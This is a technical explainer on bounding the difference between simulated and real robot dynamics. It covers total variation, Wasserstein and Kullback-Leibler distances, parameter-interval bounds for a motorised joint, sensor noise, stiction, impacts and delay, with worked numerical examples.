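# Bounding the difference between simulated and real robot dynamics

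## Simulators, real robots and the difference between their dynamics

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a robot will move. It uses the robot's masses, joint geometry, motor properties and current position to calculate where each part will be a few milliseconds after a command. Engineers use simulators to design controllers and to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a computer improves a controller by trial and error against a numerical score. Thousands of simulated robots can run at once, and a fall damages no hardware. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to make legged robots walk. It also reports a substantial gap between what these robots can do in practice and what anyone can formally guarantee to be safe.

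One obstacle to such guarantees is that the physical robot has different dynamics from the simulated one, meaning that its position and speed change according to different rules. Engineers know friction, motor strength, payload and sensor noise only within ranges, while a simulator uses one estimate of each at a time. Those ranges can be used to calculate a bound on the difference in dynamics, which is the most that the probability distribution of the real robot's next state can differ from that of the simulated robot.

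### One joint and its motor

Suppose a motor turns one joint of an arm, and a controller sends it a goal angle many times a second. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, set the simulated joint beside the real one. In their simulator the joint angle θ obeys

I_sim θ̈ = K (θ_goal − θ) − D_sim θ̇ + f

where θ̇ is the joint's speed, θ̈ its acceleration, I_sim its inertia, K the strength of the pull towards the goal, D_sim the damping and f any outside torque. The physical motor obeys

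I_real θ̈ = k (i − i_dist) − D_real θ̇ − τ_fric(θ̇) − τ_load

Here i is the current command and k is the motor's torque per unit of current. The disturbance current i_dist covers effects such as cogging, a slight unevenness in a motor's torque as it turns. The term τ_fric is friction that depends on speed, including stiction (the extra resistance of a joint at rest), and τ_load is the load.

The two equations may have different parameter values, with I_sim not equal to I_real or D_sim not equal to D_real. They also differ in form, because the simulated joint has no stiction term and its torque appears instantly, whereas a real motor takes time to produce torque.

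For this joint, the *state* s is the angle and speed, and the *action* a is the goal angle. A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action for each state, or for each history of sensor readings when the state is hidden. The *transition distribution* P(s′ | s, a) is the probability distribution over the next state s′, given the state and action. This distribution has some spread because the state doesn't capture variations in loads, bumps and electrical disturbances. A simulator with no random terms puts all the probability on one next state.

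Every step also earns a reward, say a larger one the closer the joint is to its target. The *discounted return* adds these rewards up, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π). The states, actions, transition distribution, rewards and discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*.

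The *simulator parameters* are quantities such as inertia and damping. ξ denotes one complete list of their values, and P_ξ denotes the resulting transition distribution. The best-guess values give the *nominal model*, P_nom. The *parameter set* Ξ contains every combination of values within the known limits. It is a rectangle if only inertia and damping are uncertain, and a higher-dimensional box if friction, gain and payload are uncertain too. A box is often too large because it includes combinations that cannot occur, such as a heavy payload with low inertia.

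Points far apart in the box can also produce similar dynamics. Doubling I_sim, K and D_sim together leaves the simulated joint's motion unchanged when there is no outside torque. The size of the box is therefore a poor measure of how much the dynamics can vary, so a bound has to compare the transition distributions themselves.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real decision process, and it consists mainly of a dynamics part and a perception part. They define the dynamics part as

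G_dyn = average, over the (s, a) met on the real robot, of dist( P_sim(· | s, a), P_real(· | s, a) )

where "dist" is some measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The perception part has the same form, with sensor readings in place of next states. The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

If the reality gap is zero, so is the performance gap of every policy. But a policy can have no performance gap even when the reality gap is large, because it can score equally well under two different sets of dynamics. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that successful transfer does not require a perfect simulator. A small performance gap also does not prove that a policy is good, since a policy that leaves the arm limp scores equally badly in simulation and on the real robot. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*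 (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses the similar name "sim-to-real gap" for a different quantity, the amount by which a policy's real return falls short of the best return possible on the real robot.

G_dyn averages the error, so it can be small even when the simulator is badly wrong at rare moments, such as when a foot slips. A bound that holds at every state and action gives a stronger guarantee but is usually larger.

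Sensing errors need separate treatment. Suppose a camera reports the arm's joint angle two degrees off. The joint still responds to each command from each true angle as the simulator predicts, so the transition distribution is unchanged, but the policy receives the wrong angle and picks the wrong command. *Crossing The Gap* (2020) concludes that a policy should adapt to changed dynamics and ignore changes in how the same state looks.

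Whether an error belongs to the dynamics depends on what counts as the action. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the action as the command the policy outputs, so noise added to the command afterwards belongs to the transition distribution. By the same reasoning, a weak motor counts as a dynamics error, although Aljalbout and colleagues list actuation as a separate source.

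A difference in dynamics is one kind of *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the distribution behind the training data and the one that applies in use. Here, the same state and action lead to a different distribution of next states. For example, when the joint starts at rest at 30 degrees with a goal of 40, it accelerates quickly in the simulator and a little more slowly on the bench. The slower joint is then in a state that the simulated one rarely reached. The policy acts from that state, and after a few dozen steps the robot may be spending its time in states that rarely occurred in training.

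*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects. Real transitions change future returns even from familiar states and actions, and they can also take the policy into unfamiliar ones. Wibowo and colleagues count only the changed transitions as the shift and treat the changed states as its consequence. A bound on the difference in dynamics therefore limits the error of a single step. How the errors add up also depends on the policy, which may correct them or make them worse.

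### Three distances between distributions

The definition of the dynamics gap does not specify "dist", and the choice makes a large difference. Let p be the simulated distribution of next states and q the real one, for the same state and action. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) collects the definitions of ten measures of distance between distributions, three of which recur in work on robots.

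*Total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that p and q give to any event. For a countable set of outcomes it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = max over events A of |p(A) − q(A)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

It runs from 0 to 1. Some authors leave out the half, which is worth checking before comparing two published bounds.

*Wasserstein distance* is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn p into q:

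W(p, q) = min E[ d(X, Y) ]

X follows p, Y follows q, d is the distance between two states, and the minimum runs over all ways of pairing X with Y. The result has the units of the state. If a state combines an angle with an angular speed, the analyst has to choose how to weight radians against radians per second.

*Kullback-Leibler distance*, or relative entropy, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

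KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

It ranges from 0 to infinity. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping p and q can change its value and because it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Suppose the simulator gives the joint's next speed as 1.0 radian per second with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2. One real joint has more drag than the simulated one and reaches each of those speeds with probability 0.5. A second real joint sometimes sticks, so its speed is 0 with probability 0.3, 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 1.0 with probability 0.5.

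| Real joint | Total variation | Wasserstein (rad/s) | KL(simulated ‖ real) | KL(real ‖ simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More drag | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Sometimes sticks | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.38 | infinite |

Total variation is the same for both joints because it measures how much probability has moved, not how far. Wasserstein distance is ten times larger for the joint that sticks. One of the Kullback-Leibler values is infinite because the simulator assigns zero probability to an outcome that does happen.

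Total variation can also exaggerate small differences. If the simulator always gives a speed of 1.000 and the robot always reaches 0.999, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. For a simulator without randomness, total variation is close to useless unless the model includes some noise.

*Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example showing that total variation distance can also be small when Wasserstein distance is not. Suppose an outcome is n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. As n grows, its total variation distance from a constant 0 approaches zero, but its Wasserstein distance stays at 1. Much the same can happen with a robot that fails very rarely but very violently.

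The total variation and Wasserstein distances also support different conclusions. For any quantity that lies between 0 and 1, the expected values under p and q differ by at most the total variation distance. The Wasserstein distance W gives a comparable bound only for quantities that change gradually with the state. For such a quantity, the expected values differ by at most W times its *Lipschitz constant*, the most it can change per unit change in the state. A Kullback-Leibler bound converts into a total variation bound through the inequality TV ≤ √(KL/2).

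### Coverage and residual mismatch

We can use limits on the parameters to draw conclusions about the real robot only if the simulator can imitate that robot. Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of Markov decision processes, one for each choice of unknown physical values such as friction, and assume that one member of the set represents the real environment. In the notation used here, this *coverage assumption* is that some ξ in Ξ gives P_ξ(· | s, a) = P_real(· | s, a) at every state and action.

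It can fail because the limits are too narrow, which wider limits fix, or because no parameter values match the real joint. For example, when a torque too weak to overcome stiction acts on the joint at rest, the real joint stays still, but the simulated joint accelerates at a rate equal to the torque divided by I_sim. Damping does not prevent this, because it acts only on a moving joint. No finite inertia or amount of damping therefore reproduces the real behaviour, however carefully both are measured.

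The part of the reality gap that survives the best choice of parameters is the *residual mismatch*:

ρ = min over ξ of [ max over s, a of dist( P_ξ(· | s, a), P_real(· | s, a) ) ]

Total variation and Wasserstein distance obey the triangle inequality. With either of them, and provided that Ξ contains the best-fitting values, the error of the nominal model at any state and action splits in two:

dist( P_nom, P_real ) ≤ max over ξ in Ξ of dist( P_nom, P_ξ ) + ρ

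An engineer can calculate the first term from the limits alone, but estimating ρ requires evidence from the physical robot. A bound that leaves out ρ bounds only the distance between two simulators.

ρ is probably above zero. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, name unmodeled friction, backlash (slack between gear teeth), latency and contact as the dominant error in real transfer. Similarly, Yamamori and colleagues write that in joints with high gear ratios, friction, stiction and backlash make up most of the torque and cannot be captured by a simple change of parameters.

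A robot's dynamics can also change during a run. Aljalbout and colleagues note that battery voltage sags under load and that motors behave differently as they warm. Chen and colleagues' premise requires a single ξ that fits the whole run, but there might be none, even if some ξ fits the robot at each moment.

### Three ways to respond

*System identification* estimates a particular robot's parameter values from its recorded motion, which shrinks the parameter set. A common method, described in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026), is to tune the simulator until its trajectories match the real ones. *Domain randomization* keeps the set wide and trains one policy across simulators whose parameters vary at random over a chosen range, in the hope that the real robot falls inside it. The drawback, according to Frey and colleagues, is an average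 solution that does not suit any one robot especially well. *Robust control* designs a controller whose guarantees hold for every model in a given set. Yamamori and colleagues borrow its formulation, in which the real joint is the nominal one multiplied by (1 + Δ), where Δ collects the errors in inertia and damping, while friction and load enter as separate disturbances. A feedback loop at the joint then suppresses the effects of these errors and disturbances, as far as the motor's response speed and torque limits allow. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case approach is formulated as a *robust Markov decision process*, which evaluates a policy under the worst transition distribution in the set.

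Identification does not change the simulator's equations, and neither does randomization when only the parameters vary. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) states that the parameters must capture the main discrepancy, and that significant unmodeled effects can make the predictions deviate from the real motion. When the equations themselves are wrong, some engineers add a learned correction. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes a design in which the simulator computes the coarse rigid-body motion and a neural network accounts for the forces and contacts that the simulator leaves out.

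## Deriving a bound on the dynamics from limits on friction, gain, payload and noise

A known range for friction or payload restricts the robot's next state only through an equation of motion. To fit that equation to a transition distribution, an analyst can write the next state as a predictable part plus a random part:

s′ = F(s, a, ξ) + w

F(s, a, ξ) is the next state that the equations of motion predict from the current state s, action a and parameters ξ. The noise w has zero mean and represents small disturbances that vary from step to step. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) gives a simple case in which F is the linear formula A(ξ)s + B(ξ)a, the noise is Gaussian, and the matrices A and B vary continuously with ξ.

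If the simulated and real robots have the same noise, changing the parameters shifts the distribution of next states without changing its shape. The analyst therefore calculates how much F can change across the parameter set, then converts that change into a distance between distributions.

### One joint under 2 N·m of torque

Take an arm joint that turns in a horizontal plane, so that gravity puts no load on it. The action is now a commanded torque τ in newton-metres (N·m). The motor delivers gτ, where g is its gain. Coulomb friction c is a constant torque that opposes the motion at any speed, and the inertia I includes the payload. While the joint moves forward, its acceleration is

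α = (gτ − c) / I

Suppose the limits are these:

| Parameter | Lowest | Nominal | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain g | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Coulomb friction c (N·m) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Inertia with payload I (kg·m²) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Under a command of 2 N·m, the nominal joint accelerates at (2 − 0.2) / 0.15 = 12 rad/s². The fastest joint within the limits has the highest gain, lowest friction and lightest payload, and accelerates at (2.2 − 0.1) / 0.10 = 21 rad/s². The slowest has the lowest gain, highest friction and heaviest payload, and accelerates at (1.8 − 0.3) / 0.20 = 7.5 rad/s².

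A simulator that takes explicit steps of 0.01 s holds speed and acceleration at their starting values throughout each step. With ω for the speed, the update is

θ′ = θ + 0.01 ω

ω′ = ω + 0.01 α + w

Ignoring noise, the nominal model adds 0.12 rad/s to the speed in one step, and the real joint adds between 0.075 and 0.21 rad/s. The predicted speed is therefore wrong by at most 0.09 rad/s. The angle is the same in both after this step because it depends only on the old speed, so its error appears one step later.

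The real joint can gain up to 0.09 rad/s more than predicted but at most 0.045 rad/s less, because halving an inertia changes the acceleration more than adding the same amount does. The best-guess parameters therefore do not give the smallest worst-case error. A simulator tuned to accelerate at 14.25 rad/s², halfway between the extremes, would never be off by more than 0.0675 rad/s.

Uncertainty about the payload causes most of the shift. If an engineer weighs the payload and fixes the inertia at 0.15, the largest shift drops from 0.09 to 0.02 rad/s, even if gain and friction remain as uncertain as before.

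The bound also depends on the size of the command. In *Safe Adaptation with Multiplicative Uncertainties Using Robust Safe Set Algorithm*, Noren, Zhao and Liu (2021) separate additive uncertainty, which acts on the motion whatever the command, from multiplicative uncertainty, which changes the effect of the command itself. They note that a wider safety margin copes with additive uncertainty but does not guarantee safety under multiplicative uncertainty. For the joint, friction is additive and gain is multiplicative, while inertia divides both. At 10 N·m the same limits allow a shift of 0.44 rad/s, nearly five times the figure at 2 N·m. A bound that holds for every action must use the motor's torque limit, so it will be very pessimistic for a robot that mostly uses small torques.

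### Bounding the shift over the whole parameter set

Checking only the extreme values worked here because acceleration always rises with gain and falls with friction and inertia, so the worst case must lie at one of the eight corners of the box. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation with Extrinsic Contacts* (2024) uses a similar pattern for a robot hand. When the parameter ranges are small, the set of motions that keep an object in the intended contact changes roughly monotonically with each parameter. With wider ranges, the worst case can lie inside the box, where checking the corners would miss it. The number of corners also doubles with each added parameter, so twenty parameters give more than a million.

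Interval arithmetic avoids the search by calculating with whole ranges instead of single numbers. Under the rules given in *Proving the existence of loops in robot trajectories* (2017), the difference of two intervals runs from the lowest value of one minus the highest of the other, up to the highest minus the lowest. For the joint:

[0.9, 1.1] × 2 = [1.8, 2.2]

[1.8, 2.2] − [0.1, 0.3] = [1.5, 2.1]

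[1.5, 2.1] / [0.10, 0.20] = [7.5, 21]

This range is exact only because each parameter appears once in the formula. If the same acceleration is written as gτ/I − c/I, the result is [9, 22] − [0.5, 3] = [6, 21.5]. This range is wider because the arithmetic lets I take different values in the two terms, as if the joint could be heavy in one and light in the other. It is still a valid bound, and dividing the box of parameter ranges into smaller boxes tightens it. For example, splitting the inertia range at 0.15 narrows the result to [7, 21.3]. *Efficient Set-Based Approaches for the Reliable Computation of Robot Capabilities* (2021) combines intervals with repeated splitting to find the worst case over an entire parameter space, including the accelerations that an arm can reach.

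A Lipschitz constant gives a cruder bound that needs less knowledge of the formula. At 2 N·m, the acceleration changes by at most 20 rad/s² per unit of gain, 10 per N·m of friction and 210 per kg·m² of inertia. All three maxima occur at the lightest, fastest corner. Multiplying each by the largest departure from nominal gives

20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 + 210 × 0.05 = 13.5 rad/s²

or 0.135 rad/s per step, half as much again as the true maximum. A single constant for all three parameters does worse. It has to treat a unit of gain, a newton-metre and a kilogram-metre squared as equal distances, and it gives 0.32 rad/s.

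Using the slopes at the nominal values makes the bound too small to be safe. Those slopes are 13.3, 6.7 and 80, which give a bound of 6 rad/s², or 0.06 rad/s per step, and the real joint can exceed that by half. A Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope in its region, but the region can be divided into parts that each have their own constant. *Constructing invariant tori using guaranteed Euler method* (2021) divides the state space into subregions for this reason. If we split the lower half of the joint's inertia range in two and give each piece its own constant, the bound falls from 0.135 to 0.116 rad/s.

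Robot arms have a structure that allows something better. The equation of motion for a rigid arm is

M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + G(q) = τ

where q lists the joint angles, M is the inertia matrix, C collects the effects of rotating links on one another and G is gravity. The left side is complicated in the angles but linear in the inertial parameters, once these are suitably grouped. Noren and colleagues use a two-link arm in which three grouped parameters are enough, a form they credit to a 1987 paper by Slotine and Li. Its inertia matrix has the entries

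M₁₁ = p₁ + 2p₂ cos θ₂

M₁₂ = M₂₁ = p₃ + p₂ cos θ₂

M₂₂ = p₃

where θ₂ is the angle of the second joint. No p is squared or multiplied by another. Noren and colleagues take known limits on the link masses and convert them into an interval for each p. Not every model has such a form, and *Towards Minimum-Information Adaptive Controllers for Robot Manipulators* derives sufficient conditions for one to exist, with a procedure for finding it.

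The torque is linear in the parameters, but the acceleration isn't, since solving for q̈ means dividing by the inertia matrix. A short calculation gets round this. Write the left side of the equation of motion as Y p, where Y contains only known quantities: angles, speeds and accelerations. The nominal acceleration q̈_nom satisfies the equation with the nominal parameters, and the true acceleration satisfies it with the true ones. Subtracting gives

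M(p) (q̈ − q̈_nom) = − Y (p − p_nom)

with Y evaluated at the nominal acceleration. The right side is a torque mismatch, linear in the parameter error, so its worst value lies at a corner. Dividing it by the smallest eigenvalue of M, which is the least inertia the arm presents in any direction, bounds the acceleration error.

The same method handles friction and gain, because c is a separate term and g multiplies a known command. For the single joint, the equation is Iα + c − gτ = 0. Substituting the nominal acceleration of 12 rad/s² leaves a mismatch of at most 12 × 0.05 + 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.9 N·m. Dividing this by the smallest inertia, 0.10 kg·m², gives a bound of 9 rad/s², or 0.09 rad/s per step. The bound is exact here because the combination of parameter limits that produces the largest mismatch also has the smallest inertia. It would be loose for an arm where different combinations produce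 the largest mismatch and the smallest inertia.

| Method | Bound on the shift in speed (rad/s per step) |
|---|---|
| All eight corners | 0.090 |
| Intervals, each parameter used once | 0.090 |
| Intervals, inertia used twice | 0.095 |
| Linearity in the parameters | 0.090 |
| One Lipschitz constant per parameter | 0.135 |
| One Lipschitz constant for all three | 0.317 |
| Slopes at the nominal values | 0.060 (not a valid bound) |

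The physical limits are the same in every row of this table, so the spread comes entirely from the method. A published bound that is several times too large may be so more because of the algebra used to derive it than because of the robot.

### From a shift in speed to a distance between distributions

Let Δ be the shift in the average next speed, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in both the simulator and the robot. The three distances introduced earlier then have exact formulas:

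W = Δ

TV = 2Φ(Δ / 2σ) − 1

KL = Δ² / 2σ²

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real outcomes is exactly Δ. Pairing each simulated outcome with the real outcome that has the same noise puts every pair Δ apart, so the distance is at most Δ. It is also at least Δ, because the two means differ by Δ and moving probability mass by some average distance shifts the mean by no more than that distance. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) proves both bounds for noise of any shape.

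The total variation formula comes from the single point where the two bell curves cross, halfway between their means. The distributions differ most in the probability of falling on one side of that point. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) shows that this difference is Φ(Δ/2σ) − Φ(−Δ/2σ), which equals the expression above. The Kullback-Leibler distance is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. When the first distribution is centred on zero, that logarithm at x is (Δ² − 2xΔ) / 2σ², and the average of x is zero, which leaves Δ² / 2σ².

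With Δ = 0.09 rad/s, the formulas give:

| Noise σ (rad/s) | Wasserstein (rad/s) | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 162 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.016 |

The general inequality TV ≤ √(KL/2) would give 0.90 in the middle row, where the true value is 0.63. When the shift is small relative to the noise, a more convenient approximation is Δ / (σ√(2π)), which follows from a lemma in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017). It is nearly exact in the bottom row and gives 0.72 in the middle one.

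Total variation is useless for a noiseless simulator. As σ shrinks to zero, Δ/2σ in the formula grows without limit and the distance goes to 1, whether the friction is wrong by 1% or by a factor of ten. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares the three distances on a case of this kind and concludes that Wasserstein distance best matches the intuitive sense of a model's accuracy.

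A small total variation bound is credible only if σ has been measured well, because the formula assumes the same σ for the simulated and real joints. Adding noise to the simulator to shrink the bound is therefore valid only if the real joint is equally noisy. The bottom row of the table describes a joint whose random change in speed per step is about four times the 0.12 rad/s that the motor adds, which few engineers would accept in a working arm.

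The order of operations in the simulator can also affect total variation. Suppose the simulator updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to update the angle. If it adds the noise before updating the angle, total variation stays at 0.63. If it adds the noise afterwards, the two models predict fixed angles that differ by 0.0009 rad, so total variation rises to 1, while the Wasserstein distance hardly changes.

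Real noise need not be Gaussian, and its size is known only within limits. If w is uniformly distributed over an interval of width b, total variation is Δ/b for shifts Δ smaller than b. With the same standard deviation of 0.05, this is 0.52, compared with 0.63 for Gaussian noise. If the noise is Gaussian but σ differs between simulator and robot, total variation has no known closed form in general. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) gives upper and lower bounds within a constant factor of each other.

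Wasserstein distance is easier to handle. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) uses a closed formula for the variant that averages squared distances. In one dimension this variant equals √(Δ² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²), and the ordinary Wasserstein distance never exceeds it. If the real σ is 0.06 instead of 0.05, the bound rises only from 0.0900 to 0.0906 rad/s.

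A single number doesn't show whether the real joint is consistently faster than the simulated one or just more erratic. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) divides the Wasserstein distance between two distributions on a line into four parts: a shift up, a shift down, more spread and less spread. This division would be useful to a control engineer because feedback can correct a steady shift in speed but can't predict and cancel random variation.

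### Growth over several steps

All of these figures are for one step of 0.01 s. Asadi and colleagues prove how the error can accumulate when both robots receive the same sequence of actions. If the one-step Wasserstein distance is at most Δ at every state and action, then after n steps it is at most

Δ (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

where K measures how much one step magnifies a difference between two starting states. It is the smaller of the simulator's Lipschitz constant and the real robot's. An engineer can therefore use the simulator's own constant without knowing the robot's.

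For the joint under constant torque, a difference in speed carries over unchanged, so K is 1 for the speed. The bound after ten steps is then 0.9 rad/s, which is exactly what the fastest joint reaches. If damping removed a tenth of any difference at each step, K would be 0.9 and the bound would be 0.59 rad/s after ten steps, and it would never pass 0.9 rad/s however long the run lasted. With K at 1.1, the bound is 1.43 rad/s after ten steps and keeps growing exponentially. Asadi and colleagues show that their bound is tight for deterministic linear models, but it will overstate the error for many other systems because it assumes that every step's error pushes in the worst direction.

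### Sensor noise and the policy

A wrong sensor reading reaches the motion only through the policy's action. If the true state is s and the reading is s + e, the policy issues π(s + e) instead of π(s). Let L_π be the policy's Lipschitz constant and L_a the most that the next state can change per unit of action. Then

| change in next state | ≤ L_a × L_π × | e |

For the joint, L_a is at most 0.01 × 1.1 / 0.10 = 0.11 rad/s per N·m. Suppose the policy commands 20 N·m for every radian between the joint and its target, and the encoder is off by 0.01 rad. The torque is then wrong by 0.2 N·m and the next speed by up to 0.022 rad/s. Adding the 0.09 rad/s from the physical parameters gives a total of at most 0.112 rad/s. With a policy ten times as stiff, the same encoder error changes the next speed by up to 0.22 rad/s, more than twice the contribution of gain, friction and payload together.

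Speed readings are worse, because many robots estimate speed by subtracting successive angles. If each angle is accurate to 0.001 rad, the estimated speed can be off by 0.2 rad/s over a step of 0.01 s. In *A Robust Adaptive Robot Controller*, Berghuis, Ortega and Nijmeijer (1993) designed a controller to tolerate noisy speed measurements. They avoided high-gain feedback because it can amplify noise and excite motions that the model leaves out. High gain is also a standard way to suppress errors in friction and payload, so raising it can reduce those errors while increasing the errors from noise and unmodeled motions.

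Cameras add steps to the calculation, so Mahajan and Zhang multiply three constants: how much the image changes with a property such as the camera's angle, how much the network's internal summary changes with the image, and how much the policy's choice of action changes with that summary. Their theorem on imperfect simulators keeps the dynamics error and the sensing error as separate terms.

They measure the change in the policy by the total variation distance between its action distributions, which suits a policy that chooses actions at random. A policy that outputs a single torque has no finite Lipschitz constant under this distance, for the same reason that a noiseless simulator scores 1. Their analysis also assumes that each observation could have come from only one state. If two different arm positions can produce the same image, no Lipschitz constant can make up for the lost information.

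### Sticking, impacts and delay

The bounds so far all depend on small changes having small effects, and static friction violates this. Suppose the nominal joint needs 0.3 N·m to start moving but meets only 0.2 N·m of friction once it moves. A torque of 0.299 N·m leaves it still, while 0.301 N·m accelerates it at 0.67 rad/s². As the two torques approach the threshold from either side, the difference between them vanishes but the difference in acceleration stays at about 0.67 rad/s², so the ratio of acceleration difference to torque difference has no upper limit. After one step, the velocities differ by less than 0.01 rad/s. After a second under steady torque, though, one joint is turning at about 0.67 rad/s and the other hasn't moved.

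Dry friction without this extra starting resistance is easier to bound. Its direction still flips when the joint reverses, so the acceleration jumps at zero speed and has no ordinary Lipschitz constant. *Constructing invariant tori using guaranteed Euler method* relies on a one-sided condition, which limits how fast two trajectories can separate but not how fast they can come together. Dry friction satisfies such a condition because it opposes motion, which pulls two different speeds towards each other. An abrupt drop in friction at the start of motion violates it. Interval bounds also remain valid across the jump if they include both friction directions. When the joint could be moving either way, the friction interval becomes [−0.3, 0.3] N·m and the acceleration interval at 2 N·m becomes [7.5, 25] rad/s².

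Impacts can have a much larger effect. If the joint swings towards a hard stop at 1 rad/s, it covers 0.01 rad in one step, and we assume it rebounds at half its speed. Starting 0.0101 rad from the stop, it is still moving at 1 rad/s when the step ends, but starting 0.0099 rad away, it hits the stop and ends the step at −0.5 rad/s. A difference of 0.0002 rad in position therefore changes the final velocity by 1.5 rad/s, about seventeen times the whole effect of the parameter ranges.

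Noise smooths the jump, because the position then determines only the probability of an impact. With 0.001 rad of Gaussian noise in the angle, the expected speed has a finite but large Lipschitz constant of about 600 rad/s per radian. A speed error of 0.09 rad/s produces an angle error of 0.0009 rad one step later, and near the stop that angle error alone could change the expected speed by 0.54 rad/s.

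One solution is to plan only motions in which the type of contact never changes. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation with Extrinsic Contacts* computes the motions that maintain the intended contact for each parameter combination in a box, then keeps only the motions common to all combinations. *Serving Time* (2023) takes a similar approach for an arm that carries loose objects. It encloses the planned trajectories and contact forces in polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by polynomials, and chooses motions during which the object cannot slide. While the type of contact stays the same, the equations are smooth and the earlier bounds apply. This approach doesn't work for a walking robot, because every step makes and breaks contact.

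Delay invalidates the derivation for a different reason, because the formula F(s, a, ξ) computes the next state from the present action. Suppose the joint is coasting forward when the command rises from 0 to 2 N·m, and the motor responds one step late. The nominal model predicts that the joint speeds up by 0.12 rad/s in that step, but friction slows the real joint by 0.013 rad/s. The resulting error of 0.133 rad/s is larger than any error the parameter ranges can produce, even though every parameter has its nominal value. The usual remedy is to include recent commands in the state and treat the delay as another uncertain parameter. A short delay causes only a small error if the policy changes its commands slowly.

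### Combinations that cannot occur

A box treats the parameters as independent, but they are often correlated. Suppose that as the motor warms, its gain and friction fall together, from 1.1 and 0.3 N·m when cold to 0.9 and 0.1 N·m when hot. The fastest corner of the box, with high gain and low friction, then never occurs, so the acceleration ranges from 8.5 to 19 rad/s² and the largest shift is 0.07 rad/s instead of 0.09. If heavier payloads brought more friction, that correlation would not tighten the bound, because the fastest and slowest corners would both still be possible. Noren and colleagues ignore the correlation between additive and multiplicative errors in one of their control formulas, and note that the result remains valid but may use more effort than necessary.

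Impossible parameter combinations can cause problems beyond a loose bound. Suppose the two-link arm has uniform links, each one metre long, with a first link of 1 kg and a second of between 1 and 2 kg. The grouped parameters are p₁ = m₁/3 + 4m₂/3, p₂ = m₂/2 and p₃ = m₂/3. Calculating each parameter's range separately gives [1.67, 3], [0.5, 1] and [0.33, 0.67]. The box formed by these ranges includes a corner with the lowest p₁ and p₃ but the highest p₂, which would require the second link to weigh both 1 kg and 2 kg.

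With the arm straight, the determinant of the inertia matrix M is p₁p₃ − p₃² − p₂². It is 0.19 at a true mass of 1 kg and −0.56 at the impossible corner. An arm with a negative determinant would accelerate against some pushes. In between, the determinant passes through zero, where the computed acceleration becomes infinite, as does any bound that divides by the smallest eigenvalue of M. Noren and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring p₁ > 2p₂, p₂ > p₃ and a small enough range of uncertainty. The impossible corner violates p₁ > 2p₂.

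Varying physically meaningful quantities and computing the rest from them avoids this problem. For the two-link arm, these quantities are the link masses. For robots in general, *A Differentiable Newton-Euler Algorithm for Real-World Robotics* (2021) notes that masses must be positive and inertias must obey the parallel-axis theorem, which relates a body's inertia about one axis to its inertia about another. It replaces the physical parameters with ones that can take any value and still describe a physically possible body, for instance by using the square root of a mass instead of the mass itself.

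### A separate term for residual mismatch

The effects that the equations omit also need a term. *Enhanced Robust Motion Control based on Unknown System Dynamics Estimator* (2023) adds a disturbance torque d(t) to the right side of the arm's equation to cover unmodelled dynamics, joint friction, unknown payloads and accidental collisions. When friction and payload already have their own ranges, d should cover only the remaining effects, or the bound will include friction and payload twice. If d never exceeds 0.05 N·m in the single joint, it can add 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.005 rad/s to the largest shift, which becomes 0.095 rad/s.

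How this term combines with the rest depends on the distance used. Wasserstein distances add, giving 0.090 + 0.005 = 0.095. At σ = 0.05, adding the total variation distances gives 0.63 + 0.04 = 0.67, a valid upper bound slightly above the true 0.66. Adding the Kullback-Leibler distances for the two separate shifts gives 1.62 + 0.005 ≈ 1.63, which underestimates the true value of 1.81 for the combined shift.

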